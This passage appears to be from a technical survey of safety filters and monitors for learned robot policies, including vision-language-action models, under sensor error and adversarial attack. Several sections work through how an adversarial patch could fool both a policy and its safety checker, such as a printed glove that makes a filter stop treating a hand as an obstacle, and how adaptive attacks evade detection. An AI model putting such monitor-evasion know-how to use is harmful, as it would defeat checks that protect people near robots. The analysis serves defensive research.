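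With γ = 0.2, a step of 0.1 seconds and the wall 2.0 metres away, the limit is 0.2 × 1.5/0.1 = 3.0 metres per second. After one step at that speed, the wall is 1.7 metres away and the limit falls to 2.4. If the policy outputs 3.5 metres per second at the start, the filter reduces it to 3.0, the closest speed that meets the condition. It would leave an output of 1 metre per second unchanged.

Slowing from 3.0 to 2.4 metres per second in a tenth of a second takes a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared. A robot that can brake at only 5 could not slow down that fast, so this *h* would not be a valid barrier function for it. With γ = 0.1, the robot would start at no more than 1.5 metres per second and need to brake at only 1.5 metres per second squared. Designers can also make *h* depend on speed. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) presents a method that instead predicts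 where a backup controller would take the machine and requires an extra margin along that path for errors in the state estimate.

### Allowing for a known error

If the distance reading of 2.0 metres may be wrong by up to 0.4 metres, the wall could be only 1.6 metres away. The margin would then be 1.1 metres and the speed limit 2.2 metres per second. That speed is also safe if the wall is farther away, so the filter needs to consider only the shortest possible distance.

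Suppose an attacker makes a wall 1.0 metre away look 2.0 metres away. The safe limit is 1.0 metre per second, but the filter allows 2.2. The 1.0-metre error exceeds the 0.4 metres the designers allowed for, so the guarantee no longer holds. If the attacker keeps adding a metre to each reading and the robot drives as fast as the filter permits, it crosses the 0.5-metre line at about 1.2 metres per second and hits the wall at about 0.2.

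Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, extended this idea to machines whose response to a command depends on their state. Their condition applies to the rate at which *h* changes, which the filter calculates at the estimated state *x̂*:

rate of change of *h* ≥ −α(*h*(*x̂*)) + ε(*a* + *b*‖*u*‖)

Like γ, the function α sets how fast the margin may shrink, and ε is the largest error in the estimate. The constant *a* accounts for how that error affects the margin and the part of the machine's motion that doesn't depend on the command. The term *b*‖*u*‖ grows with the size of the command *u*, because the effect of a larger command is less certain. For the robot and the wall, *b* is zero because driving at 1 metre per second closes the gap at the same rate wherever the robot is. The condition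 again gives 2.2 metres per second.

When *b* isn't zero, a large enough ε can rule out every command. Dean and colleagues derive the largest error for which a permitted command always exists. They also note that engineers often add a slack term that lets the filter violate the condition slightly when no command satisfies it, which weakens the guarantee.

The measurement-robust filter was tested on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. A learned model estimated the Segway's position and tilt from camera images, and the filter allowed for errors of up to 0.2. An ordinary barrier filter let the Segway leave its safe set, while the measurement-robust filter kept it inside. The largest error in the successful run was 0.201, so the guarantee no longer strictly applied, but the vehicle still had some margin.

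The method derives the error bound from the training data, since the model should be more accurate near states that appear in many training images. It assumes that a given state always produces the same image. An attacker who tapes a patch to the wall violates that assumption, because the same state now produces an image unlike any in the training set.

A larger error bound protects against stronger attacks but makes the robot less useful even when nobody attacks it. If the cup in the kitchen is 15 cm from a person's hand and the gripper has to stay 10 cm away from the hand, the filter still lets the gripper reach the cup with an error bound of 4 cm. With a bound of 6 cm, the filter can guarantee only 9 cm of separation, so it stops the gripper from reaching the cup.

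### Calculating the bound for each image

GUARDIAN, the filter that Rober and colleagues tested on a simulated aircraft, calculates a new bound for each image. It assumes that the attacker has changed no pixel by more than ε, so the true image lies within ε of the camera's image. Network verification software then bounds the position and heading that the neural network could output for any image in that range.

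Because the software can't try every such image, it finds two linear functions of the pixel values, one that never exceeds the network's output and one that never falls below it. The extremes of a linear function are easy to find, because the sign of each pixel's weight determines which way to move that pixel by ε. For example, if the absolute values of the weights add up to 50 and ε is 0.021, the attacker can raise the upper function by at most 1.05. GUARDIAN then widens the resulting range by the network's ordinary error, which engineers have to establish beforehand.

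To pick an action, GUARDIAN uses reachability analysis, which treats control as a game against disturbances such as wind. The value *V*(*x*) is the smallest safety margin the machine will ever have, starting from state *x*, if the controller plays as well as possible and the disturbances are as bad as possible. Software calculates it in advance by working backwards in time:

*V*<sub>k</sub>(*x*) = min( *c*(*x*), max<sub>u</sub> min<sub>d</sub> *V*<sub>k+1</sub>(next state) )

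Here *c*(*x*) is the margin in the current state, *u* is the action and *d* is the disturbance. If *V*(*x*) is zero or more, the state is recoverable.

During operation, the filter calculates the lowest *V* the proposed action could lead to from any state in the range. If that value is zero or more, the filter allows the action. If not, it chooses the action that makes the lowest *V* as high as possible.

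Even the best action may leave the lowest *V* below zero, because the range can include unrecoverable states. The proof handles this case by comparing steering directions. Suppose steering further right is safer for every doubtful state in the range. The true state was recoverable, so some steering angle would keep the aircraft safe. Full right steering is at least as safe as that angle, so the filter can choose it without knowing the true state.

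This argument requires the command to be a single number, such as a steering angle, and the safe direction to be the same in every state the system might be in. If the range of possible states covered both edges of the runway, steering right would help at one edge and cause an accident at the other. Engineers can check in advance whether states near each boundary have a common safe direction, but the system has to check during operation that the range is small enough.

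### What the GUARDIAN tests cover

In the runway test, the aircraft had to stay within 10 metres of the centreline while taxiing at 5 metres per second. The attacker could change each pixel of the 8-by-16-pixel image by up to 0.021. The attack steered the aircraft off the runway when there was no filter, but GUARDIAN kept it on. GUARDIAN took about 0.032 seconds per decision, within the control step of 0.1 seconds.

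For about 3 metres of the route, the range of possible positions extended past the edge of the runway. The filter commanded the sharpest possible right turn, as the proof requires. Rober and colleagues then sampled 100,000 trajectories consistent with the calculated ranges, and all of them stayed on the runway. These were paths the aircraft might have taken during one attacked run, not separate attacks, so they check the proof's reasoning more than they test the filter against different attackers.

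The limit of 0.021 also describes a faint change to the whole image, not an adversarial patch. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the attacker can change the image by a total of 128 × 0.021, or about 2.7. Turning three black pixels white changes it by 3. For an estimator that weights every pixel equally, a three-pixel patch could therefore cause a larger error than GUARDIAN allowed for. Raising ε to 1 would cover patches anywhere, but it would also allow every possible image, which would make the range useless to the filter.

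Another test shows the advantage of recalculating the bound. A simulated vehicle estimated its position from its distances to four landmarks, and an attacker could alter each distance by up to 0.05 metres. With the landmarks in a triangular layout, the attack caused larger errors in some parts of the area. GUARDIAN's ranges grew in those parts, and the filter kept the vehicle farther from the boundary. All the sampled runs with GUARDIAN stayed safe, whereas an ordinary reachability filter let some vehicles leave the permitted area.

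Rober and colleagues also compared GUARDIAN with three barrier-function filters on a system with one variable, in which the same sensor error did far more harm near the lower boundary than near the upper one. A robust filter with a fixed error margin was needlessly cautious near the upper boundary, while one with an adaptive margin let the system cross the lower boundary. The measurement-robust filter kept the system safe but farther from the boundaries than GUARDIAN did. When the team doubled the attack strength, that filter could no longer find a permitted command, while GUARDIAN still kept the system safe. The comparison favors GUARDIAN because a system with one variable and one command easily meets GUARDIAN's assumptions.

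### When the robot could pass on either side

Steering around an obstacle is harder. Suppose a robot is driving straight at a pole, and it is uncertain whether the pole is slightly to the robot's left or slightly to its right. The robot should turn away from the pole, but the correct direction depends on which side the pole is on. If the filter allows only commands that are safe in every possible state, braking may be the only option.

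In an August 2026 follow-up, *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, Rober, Jia and How showed that GUARDIAN has this problem. They simulated a vehicle steering past a round obstacle to a goal, with 1,000 runs for each filter and error level. When the position estimate was wrong, GUARDIAN often failed to choose a side and ran out of time. It also allowed some collisions because its assumptions did not hold.

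An alternative, DMR-CBF, splits the barrier condition in two. It assumes the worst possible state when calculating how the margin changes without any command, but uses the estimated state to calculate what a command will do, so it can commit to one side. The risk is that the command has a different effect in the true state. After choosing a command, the filter can check whether the remaining margin covers this risk, and only commands that pass have a safety guarantee. A faster version, NMR-CBF, sets the extra margin with a small neural network and has no safety guarantee.

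The team then simulated a four-rotor drone with 12 state variables. They left GUARDIAN out because its reachability calculation was infeasible for a system of that size. The table gives results at an error setting of 0.3.

| Filter | Unsafe runs | Runs that timed out | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier function | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
| Robust, adaptive margin | 15.7% | 0% | 0.54 ms |
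| Robust, larger fixed margin | 3.8% | 0% | 0.59 ms |
| One command for all possible states | 0% | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
| DMR-CBF | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| NMR-CBF | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

The errors in these runs were constant offsets that the team drew at random within the bound. An attacker would look for the most damaging offset or sequence of offsets, and might find one that defeats the NMR-CBF despite the zeros in the table.

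A test on a real Unitree Go2 robot dog had a similar limitation. The robot had to walk past two obstacles using only its own estimate of how far it had moved. It underestimated that distance by up to 18%, and the team added a sideways error of 15 cm. The robot avoided both obstacles in all 10 trials with NMR-CBF and in 7 of 10 with an ordinary barrier filter, a difference that could be due to chance. The team had also set the error bound to cover both errors, so the test didn't show how the filter handles errors outside that bound.

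### One constraint for each set of honest sensors

An error bound is of little use if an attacker can make a sensor report any value. *Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that the attacker controls only a limited number of a drone's sensors. The filter does not rely on any particular sensor. It first finds the plausible state for each set of sensors that could be the uncompromised ones, allowing for a limited amount of noise.

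For every plausible state *x*<sub>i</sub>, the filter adds a barrier condition:

*h*(next state from *x*<sub>i</sub>) ≥ (1 − γ)*h*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) + Δ<sub>i</sub>

The term Δ<sub>i</sub> is a margin for noise. Of the commands that satisfy every condition, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's. If one of the wall robot's distance sensors reads 2.0 metres and the other reads 1.0, and there is no noise, the two speed limits are 3.0 and 1.0 metres per second, so the robot may drive at up to 1.0. This protects the robot however large the false reading is, as long as the other sensor is accurate.

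The drone had two readings each for its position and speed along two horizontal axes. One of these eight readings could be false, so the filter had to consider eight sets of seven readings, each leaving out a different one. Tan and colleagues left balancing to the drone's autopilot and modelled only how the drone's speed follows a speed command. This let them use a linear model with four variables, even though the drone's full motion is far from linear.

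In simulation, the drone flew between waypoints 5.7 metres from the centre along each axis, inside a square fence at 6 metres. On a real drone, the waypoints were at 2.8 metres and the fence at 3. Tan and colleagues falsified one position reading in four ways:

| Attack on the position reading | Simulation, ordinary filter | Real drone, ordinary filter |
|---|---|---|
| Replace it with a constant | Left the fenced area | Left the fenced area |
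| Multiply it by 0.2 (simulation) or 0.25 (real) | Left the fenced area | Left the fenced area |
| Add 0.5 m (simulation) or 1.5 m (real) | Stayed inside | Left the fenced area |
| Add random noise | Stayed inside | Stayed inside |

The multiplication attack is dangerous because it makes a drone 3 metres from the centre appear to be only 0.75 metres away. A controller that relied on this reading would steer the drone towards 11.2 metres, where the reading would match the 2.8-metre waypoint. In every case where the drone had left the fenced area, the secure filter brought it back and kept it inside. With the 1.5-metre shift, the filter kept the drone out of part of the permitted area on one side because it had to allow for both the true and false positions.

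The team switched on the secure filter only after the attack had begun, so these experiments show that a drone can recover but don't show that the filter would have protected it throughout. On the real drone, the second set of readings was also a software copy of the first, to which the team added the attack. Readings from separate satellite receivers and motion sensors would differ slightly even without an attack, so the filter would need larger noise margins. Tan and colleagues leave testing with separate sensors, and physical attacks on the sensors, to future work.

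Sometimes no command satisfies every condition. If one set of sensors places the drone half a metre beyond the eastern fence and another places it half a metre beyond the western one, the conditions require it to fly west and east at once. The filter then commands zero velocity. Hovering is a sensible fallback for a drone alone inside a fence, but it wouldn't help if a vehicle were heading towards the drone. The safety proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that a permitted command always exists. The team says that this assumption is hard to verify, and that under some attacks any command would carry a risk.

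### Statistical bounds and their weakness

The filters described so far need a limit that always holds. Conformal prediction provides one that holds with a chosen probability, and it works with any neural network because it requires only test data. An engineer collects *n* images whose true states are known, measures the network's error on each, and sorts the errors by size. To be right with probability 1 − α, the bound is the *k*th smallest error, where

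*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 images and α = 0.05, that is the 95th smallest error. If the next image comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than the bound. This assumes exchangeability, which means that the order in which the images arrive makes no difference to their probabilities.

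If the bound came to 0.3 metres, the wall robot's speed limit would be 2.4 metres per second. But the 95% applies to each image, so if a robot processes 10 images a second, its error could exceed the bound about once every two seconds on average.

An attacker breaks the assumption that calibration and test images are comparable by choosing an image because its error is large. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, propose attacking the calibration images too. If the attacks have the same strength, the two sets of images are comparable again. In their image classification tests, with a target of 90%, coverage stayed between 88 and 92% over a range of attack strengths. Outside that range, stronger attacks lowered it. Their attack took a single optimisation step, so a bound calibrated this way may not hold against a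 patch optimised for hours.

Some researchers raise the bound by the largest amount that an attack could add to the error. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses this method for a problem that arises without an attacker. When engineers change a controller, the machine visits different states, so the old test data no longer represent them. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses network verification to find how much an attack could add. But as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out for a related method, finding the worst case for every calibration image is a certification problem. A statistical bound therefore still requires limiting the attacker and verifying the network.

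*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) combines conformal prediction with a shield, which is a list of permitted actions for each state. The paper uses a simulated wheeled robot on a taxiway, with five possible positions, three headings and three actions. The shield permits an action in a given state if the risk of reaching an unsafe state within five steps is at most a threshold λ, assuming the robot takes the best possible actions afterwards. A neural network outputs a set of states that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, and the robot may take only actions that are permitted in every state in the set.

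Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% or more made the sets of possible states larger. The robot left the taxiway or turned too far much less often, but it got stuck more often because no action was permitted in every state in the set. At 95%, it rarely got stuck and completed its run more often than with an ordinary shield that relied on a single state estimate. These results come from a mathematical model of the robot that used the network's measured error rates, and the tests didn't include attacks on the images.

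Scarbro and colleagues have not yet proved a guarantee for the shielded robot. Their calibration images came from random positions on the taxiway, but a shielded robot visits some positions more than others, so exchangeability fails even without an attacker. They do prove that with perfect perception and no stuck states, the probability of failure within *n* steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)<sup>*n*</sup>. With λ = 0.1, the strictest value they tested, this bound is about 96% over 30 steps, though the robot may do far better in practice.

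### Large images and many joints

The runway network takes in 128 pixel values, while a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems on which developers now compare verification tools. One benchmark uses vision transformers, which many VLA models use in their vision encoders. The benchmark's transformers have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and correctly classify about 60% of images of 32 by 32 pixels. The tools have 100 seconds to prove that changing each colour value by up to 1/255 can't change the classification. OpenVLA has about 7 billion parameters, roughly 100,000 times as many as these transformers.

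That benchmark leaves out cases that a quick method can already prove, so the time limit overstates how long an average image would take. The competition also includes larger networks, such as an image classifier with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. The tools get an average of 20 minutes for each of that classifier's 18 problems, while a robot arm needs an answer in a fraction of a second. GUARDIAN is fast because it uses only a quick method, which always produces a range, but for a large network that range may be too wide to be useful.

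Another benchmark avoids large inputs by placing an image generator in front of a taxiing controller. The software then has to handle only four inputs, two for the aircraft's state and two for variations in the scene. A proof of this kind covers only images that the generator can produce, and these are unlikely to include one with an adversarial patch.

A filter can avoid having to verify the whole VLA model by using a separate, much smaller network that estimates only where the person's hand is. Rober and colleagues' approach seems most realistic with a small network like this, though they have tested it only on very small images and on distance measurements.

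Robots with many joints pose a different problem, because reachability analysis usually divides each variable into steps and calculates *V* for every combination. With 50 steps per variable, the three variables of the taxiing aircraft give 125,000 combinations, while the 14 variables of a seven-joint arm give about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup>. Approximating *V* with a neural network avoids calculating every combination, but the approximation then needs its own proof.

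Barrier functions scale much better because the filter checks only the current state and its immediate future, which is why the 12-variable drone needed less than a millisecond per step. Researchers have already fitted barrier filters to VLA models. An arm's motor controllers could do the job of the autopilot on Tan and colleagues' drone, so the filter would only have to choose joint speeds. Each part of the arm that might hit the hand would add one condition, and two plausible hand positions would double the number of conditions, which is still manageable.

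Making sure that the arm can always satisfy these conditions is harder, especially if the hand moves. Suppose the gripper is 20 cm from the hand and has to stay at least 10 cm away. With the wall robot's settings, it can approach a motionless hand at up to 0.2 metres per second. If the hand might come towards it at 0.5 metres per second, the gripper has to retreat at 0.3 metres per second or more, which may be impossible if there is a cupboard behind it or a joint is already at its limit. To avoid having to retreat, the gripper would have to stay at least 35 cm from the hand, too far away to pick up a cup beside the hand.

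## Does the checker need its own sensors?

In simulated tests, robot policies often knock over obstacles that are clearly visible to their cameras. A checker that uses the same cameras can prevent many of these collisions, because the images are correct and the policy fails to avoid what they show. An adversarial patch is harder to handle because it may mislead both the policy and the checker. A measurement that the patch can't alter helps in that case, but only with the part of the scene it covers. Joint angles, for example, describe only the robot and not the obstacles around it.

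### Barrier filters that share the cameras

A barrier filter needs the position and size of each obstacle, but a VLA model outputs only movements. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called AEGIS that estimates the position and size of one obstacle. A vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image and names the object most likely to get in the way, such as "red milk carton". A second network draws a box around that object in the image. AEGIS then converts the depth measurements inside the box into 3D points and fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses them. It models the gripper as another ellipsoid, and the filter keeps the two apart.

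LIBERO's own scenes rarely put anything in the arm's way, so the team built SafeLIBERO, which adds an obstacle to 16 LIBERO tasks. The obstacle stands close to the target object at level I and blocks the arm's path at level II. Across 50 episodes of each of the 32 scenarios, π0.5 avoided collisions only 17.1% of the time. AEGIS raised this to 68.9%. It also raised task success from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because an obstacle that the arm knocks over can hide the target.

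A theorem guarantees that the gripper never hits the obstacle if AEGIS has picked the right object and the ellipsoids enclose both the object and the gripper. This guarantee assumes accurate perception, and almost a third of the episodes still had a collision. Hu and colleagues mainly blame perception errors, such as the vision-language model naming the wrong object or the software discarding too many depth points. Some of the other collisions were caused by parts of the arm behind the gripper, which the filter doesn't cover.

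AEGIS is too slow to repeat the naming step while the arm moves. KNOWS, which Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, designed for moving obstacles, avoids that step by taking the target from the policy itself. A segmentation network outlines every movable object in each new image, and depth measurements give the position of each object's centre. KNOWS then reads one of π0.5's attention heads, a small part of the network that weights some regions of the image more than others. For each object *i*, it calculates

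*d*<sub>i</sub> = (attention on the object) / (area of the object in the image)

with both quantities summed over the last few frames. The object with the highest *d* counts as the target, and everything else counts as an obstacle. If the top two values are too close together, KNOWS treats every object as an obstacle. If the filter can't find a permitted action, it stops the arm.

Park and colleagues added a third level to SafeLIBERO in which the obstacle moves for 1.5 seconds during the episode. They compared KNOWS with a filter that received the obstacle's exact position from the simulator at the start and never updated it. The table gives the share of episodes with a collision.

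| Suite | Level I: no filter | Level I: fixed at start | Level I: KNOWS | Level III: no filter | Level III: fixed at start | Level III: KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 86.5% | 26.0% | 32.5% | 84.5% | 62.0% | 29.0% |
| Object | 83.0% | 4.0% | 6.5% | 48.5% | 50.0% | 14.0% |
| Goal | 95.0% | 9.0% | 10.0% | 90.0% | 90.5% | 30.5% |
| Long | 86.0% | 32.0% | 45.5% | 82.0% | 80.5% | 34.0% |

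On Spatial level I, KNOWS raised the share of episodes that were both successful and collision-free from 13.5% to 53.0%, although overall success fell from 67.5% to 63.0%. With moving obstacles, the filter that never updated was often no better than no filter.

KNOWS adds 49.3 milliseconds to each control step, including 19.3 milliseconds for segmentation. This is just under the 50 milliseconds available at 20 steps per second. The total excludes reading the attention, which takes 0.8 milliseconds, and the policy's own computation, which takes about 30 milliseconds per step. The policy and the filter therefore have to run in parallel to keep that rate. The team measured them on separate graphics cards.

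Park and colleagues describe the moving obstacles as adversarial, but the obstacles only moved against the robot, and nobody altered the images. So the tests show how well KNOWS follows a changing scene, but not what it does when the scene misleads the network.

### Following a hazard and covering the arm

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) uses AEGIS's method to name and locate the obstacle, then tracks it by following a set of pixels from frame to frame. Each tracking update takes about 3 milliseconds and runs every fifth control step. The filter uses five ellipsoids to protect the gripper, wrist and forearm. Across six types of hazard motion, including a stationary hazard, it reduced the share of simulated episodes with a collision from 65.62% to 27.27%. Task success hardly changed, going from 62.93% to 61.38%.

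On a real SO-101 arm, the filter reduced contact with the hazard from 11 of 16 episodes to 3 of 16. The same external camera supplied images to the policy and colour and depth to the filter.

Agarwal and Raghunathan also measured how much of the remaining harm comes from perception. In one condition, their filter had a collision rate of 22.44% with camera estimates and 18.43% with the hazard's exact shape and motion from the simulator. Better perception would therefore have prevented less than a fifth of those collisions, which casts some doubt on Hu and colleagues' explanation for AEGIS, though the two filters differ. Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter also can't guarantee much, because it lets the policy's original action through when it can't find a safe one. KNOWS stops the arm in that case.

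*VLPSA* (2026) extends the protection to the robot's whole body. It improved collision avoidance in every case, but it made some tasks harder to complete, and its perception is less reliable when one object hides another.

The accuracy a checker needs depends on how it works. When Agarwal and Raghunathan shifted the hazard's ellipsoid by 25 mm, their barrier filter kept 92.0% of its benefit, and at 50 mm it kept 72.6%. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) tested a checker that simulates the policy's next movement in an exact copy of the scene and, if the simulation predicts harm, looks for a better movement. Random position errors with a median of 3.18 mm removed 70% of its benefit on LIBERO's Spatial suite and 34% on Long. Small errors matter for Bolla's checker because it has to predict whether the arm will push an object by more than 5 mm, whereas a barrier filter that keeps the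 arm at a distance from the hazard can be wrong by centimetres and still prevent most collisions.

Neither test used an attack, which could do more harm.

### How one patch could mislead both

A patch that misleads the policy could also make KNOWS pick the wrong target. In the kitchen example, suppose KNOWS tracks both the cup and the person's hand. The cup covers 1,000 pixels and receives 10% of the attention, while the hand covers 2,000 pixels and receives 5%. Per thousand pixels, the cup scores 10 and the hand 2.5, so KNOWS correctly treats the hand as an obstacle. Now suppose the person puts on a glove printed with an adversarial patch. If the patch raises the hand's share to 40% and lowers the cup's to 5%, the hand scores 20 and the cup 5. KNOWS would then remove the hand from the list of obstacles, and the filter would let the gripper approach it.

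A patch on the bare table would probably do less damage. The attention it draws doesn't fall on any tracked object, so the scores might all drop until KNOWS could no longer pick a target. KNOWS would then treat everything as an obstacle, and the arm couldn't pick up the cup.

Nobody appears to have tested KNOWS or AEGIS with an adversarial patch, so this attack is inferred from separate results, but each step has some support. Zhang and colleagues built a patch that draws OpenVLA's attention to itself. Tae and Lee successfully attacked π0.5, the model that KNOWS was tested with, although they did not measure the attention head that KNOWS reads. In *TRAP*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made a policy carry out a task of the attacker's choice, targeting a type of VLA model that writes out or marks its plan before moving. A printed patch, which may be disguised as a tablecloth, changes the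 plan so that the robot might, for example, hand somebody a knife when told to hand over an apple. If such a policy attends to the knife, a filter that reads its attention will exempt the knife.

Park and colleagues' data also suggest that the attention signal is weakest when the policy is likely to fail, which is when a check matters most. They recorded 80 episodes from the Long suite without using attention for control, and compared *d* on the correct object early in each episode. In a randomly chosen pair of one successful and one failed episode, the successful one had the higher value 89% of the time. The team sees a low *d* as a useful warning signal, which it may be, but it also means that KNOWS is more likely to misidentify the target in those episodes.

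AEGIS doesn't have this weakness, because a separate vision-language model chooses the obstacle, so a patch that misleads only the policy would leave the filter intact. The attacker would need a patch that also fools the vision-language model or the network that draws the box. That is harder, but feasible for someone who can optimise against several networks at once. Even without an attacker, the vision-language model gave the hazard a plausible but wrong name in 6 of 624 episodes in one of Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests, and the filter guarded another object.

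All three systems use depth, which a flat patch doesn't change, but only where a network has already found an object in the colour image. If a patch makes that network fail to detect the hand, the depth camera still measures the distance to the hand correctly, but the filter doesn't use the measurement.

A checker can depend even more closely on the policy. *Adaptive Safety Probing for Resource-Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* describes a monitor that predicts the intended grasp target from the policy's hidden states, the intermediate numbers inside the network. This takes little extra computation because the policy has already computed them, but a patch that corrupts the hidden states also corrupts the monitor's input. Bolla's experiments suggest a further limit unrelated to attacks. Learned critics distinguished dangerous situations from safe ones fairly well, but they ranked the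 available actions in a given situation barely better than chance. That was true even of a critic that received exact object positions.

*Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (Ghosh, Sow and Zhang, 2026) is the nearest test of a safety filter with corrupted inputs. Ghosh and colleagues tested six filters on a simulated humanoid robot, either adding random noise to the obstacle distances the filters used or delaying those distances by up to 10 steps. With noise, the robot collided much more often under one older type of filter, which pushes it away from obstacles with imaginary repulsive forces, while a barrier filter stayed fairly stable. Ghosh and colleagues call the results preliminary, and because the noise was random, they are weak evidence about an optimised attack.

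### What shared failures cost

Suppose the policy and its checker each fail once in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the robot needs them to work. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. If some failures have a common cause, engineers can estimate the joint rate by splitting each channel's failure probability *p* into a shared fraction β and a separate fraction 1 − β:

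P(both fail) = β*p* + (1 − β)²*p*²

With *p* = 0.001, this gives:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both channels fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | About 1 in 2,000 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 |

When only a tenth of the failures are shared, both channels fail together about 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Almost all of these joint failures come from the common cause, so eliminating every separate failure in both channels would lower the joint rate by less than 1%. Adding a third channel with the same common cause would not help much, since all three would still fail together about once in 10,000 demands. Engineers have to remove the common cause, for example by giving the checker a different kind of sensor.

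Failure rates from ordinary operation say little about an attack, because the attacker looks for the common cause on purpose. A more useful calculation is

P(both fail) = P(policy fails) × P(checker fails, given that the policy has failed)

If a patch fools the policy 90% of the time and the checker fails independently 1 time in 1,000, both fail in 0.09% of attacks. If the checker instead fails in half of the cases in which the policy does, both fail in 45% of attacks. Tests of KNOWS and AEGIS would have to measure how often both fail together under attack, because an engineer can't work that out from collision rates on clean images.

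### Comparing the image with the joint angles

The visual-proprioceptive check that Wang and colleagues published in November 2026 uses the robot's joint angles, which show where the arm really is and which a patch can't alter. The check is based on the observation that attacks that work across many tasks change where the arm appears to be. For example, the attack by Fu and colleagues suppresses the features of the real arm and plants arm-like features in the patch.

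The software samples points on the surface of the wrist, palm and gripper, calculates their positions in space from the joint angles, and projects them into the camera image. The vision encoder divides the image into a grid of cells, so the projected points show which cells the arm should appear in.

Next, the software finds out where the features place the arm. From clean training images, the team calculated what features of arm cells and background cells typically look like, including how much they vary. During operation, each cell *k* gets a score

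*R*<sub>k</sub> = (distance from typical background features) − (distance from typical arm features)

so a high score means that the cell looks like part of the arm. The software turns the scores into weights *w*<sub>k</sub> that add up to 1, with most of the weight on the most arm-like cells. The discrepancy is

*D* = √( Σ *w*<sub>k</sub> *r*<sub>k</sub>² )

where *r*<sub>k</sub> is the distance from cell *k* to the nearest cell in which the arm should appear. If all the weight lies where the joint angles predict, *D* is zero. If 5% of it lies on a patch 10 cells away, *D* is √(0.05 × 100), or about 2.2 cells.

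When *D* exceeds a threshold, the software finds the cells that contribute most to the discrepancy and hides them from the vision encoder one at a time until *D* falls below the threshold or the software reaches a limit. It never hides the cells where the arm should appear. The policy then acts on what remains, so the robot can keep attempting the task instead of stopping.

The team set the threshold without using any attacks, by adding random noise patches to clean images and allowing at most 5% false alarms. The method detected 97.8% of attacked images for OpenVLA and 93.8% for π0, with false alarms on 1.7% and 0.9% of clean ones. At six images a second, a 1.7% rate means a false alarm about every 10 seconds. Each alarm hides only a few cells, which does little harm, and success without an attack stayed about the same. The same rate would be intolerable if each alarm stopped the arm.

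The table gives task success averaged over LIBERO's four suites, with 100 episodes per suite.

| Policy | Attack | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| OpenVLA | Action-error patch | 0% | 64.3% |
| OpenVLA | Fu and colleagues' patch | 2.0% | 62.3% |
| OpenVLA | Picture of a second arm | 4.0% | 60.3% |
| π0 | None | 92.0% | 91.8% |
| π0 | Fu and colleagues' patch | 21.3% | 89.3% |
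| π0 | Picture of a second arm | 45.3% | 83.0% |

The picture of a second arm best shows what the joint angles contribute. It looks natural, so detectors that search for odd textures or unusual features do badly. For OpenVLA, the new check scored a randomly chosen attacked image higher than a randomly chosen clean one 97.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% for the best of five image-only detectors.

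On a real WidowX arm, OpenVLA had to pick up a yellow duck and place it in a blue bowl. It succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without an attack and in 5 of 20 under a patch attack. With the defence on, the attack was detected in all 20 trials and OpenVLA completed the task in 16. The detection result is encouraging, but a detector that misses one attack in ten would still catch all 20 about 12% of the time.

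*ActFovea* (2026) also compares different sources of information, in this case the images, the robot's state and its planned actions. When the arm moves, its joint angles change, but the arm in a frozen image stays where it was. If *ActFovea* confirms that somebody is replaying an old image, it stops the robot.

### Attacks that know about the check

Wang and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks on OpenVLA, both based on the action-error patch. The first penalised the patch for changing the features of the real arm. In the second, the attacker had full knowledge of the check and penalised the patch for raising *D*. With a small penalty, both patches still disrupted the robot, and the second was still easy to detect. As the penalty grew, the patches became less effective, until they did about as much harm as random noise.

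This is better evidence than most defences in this field have, but it covers one family of attack on one model and one suite. The penalty conflicts with the action-error objective, perhaps because the easiest way to cause large errors is to imitate an arm. An attack that works another way might not face the same conflict.

The position of the patch is another possible weakness. The team tested patches at 50 positions, the closest of them one to three cells from the arm, and detection remained good. A sticker on the gripper would lie inside the region where the arm should appear. There *r*<sub>k</sub> is zero, so arm-like features on the sticker would add nothing to *D*, and the software would never hide those cells. Tae and Lee put their patch on the gripper in the wrist camera's view, but Wang and colleagues did not test that attack. The check might still notice a sticker that disturbs features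 elsewhere in the image.

The check also relies on correct joint readings and an accurate record of the camera's position and orientation. An attacker who can falsify the joint readings could make them agree with the patch. *D* also rises without any attack if a knock turns the camera by a few degrees. The team presents detecting such shifts as a second use for the check, and a robot's owner would want to know about them, but an alarm doesn't distinguish an attack from a moved camera.

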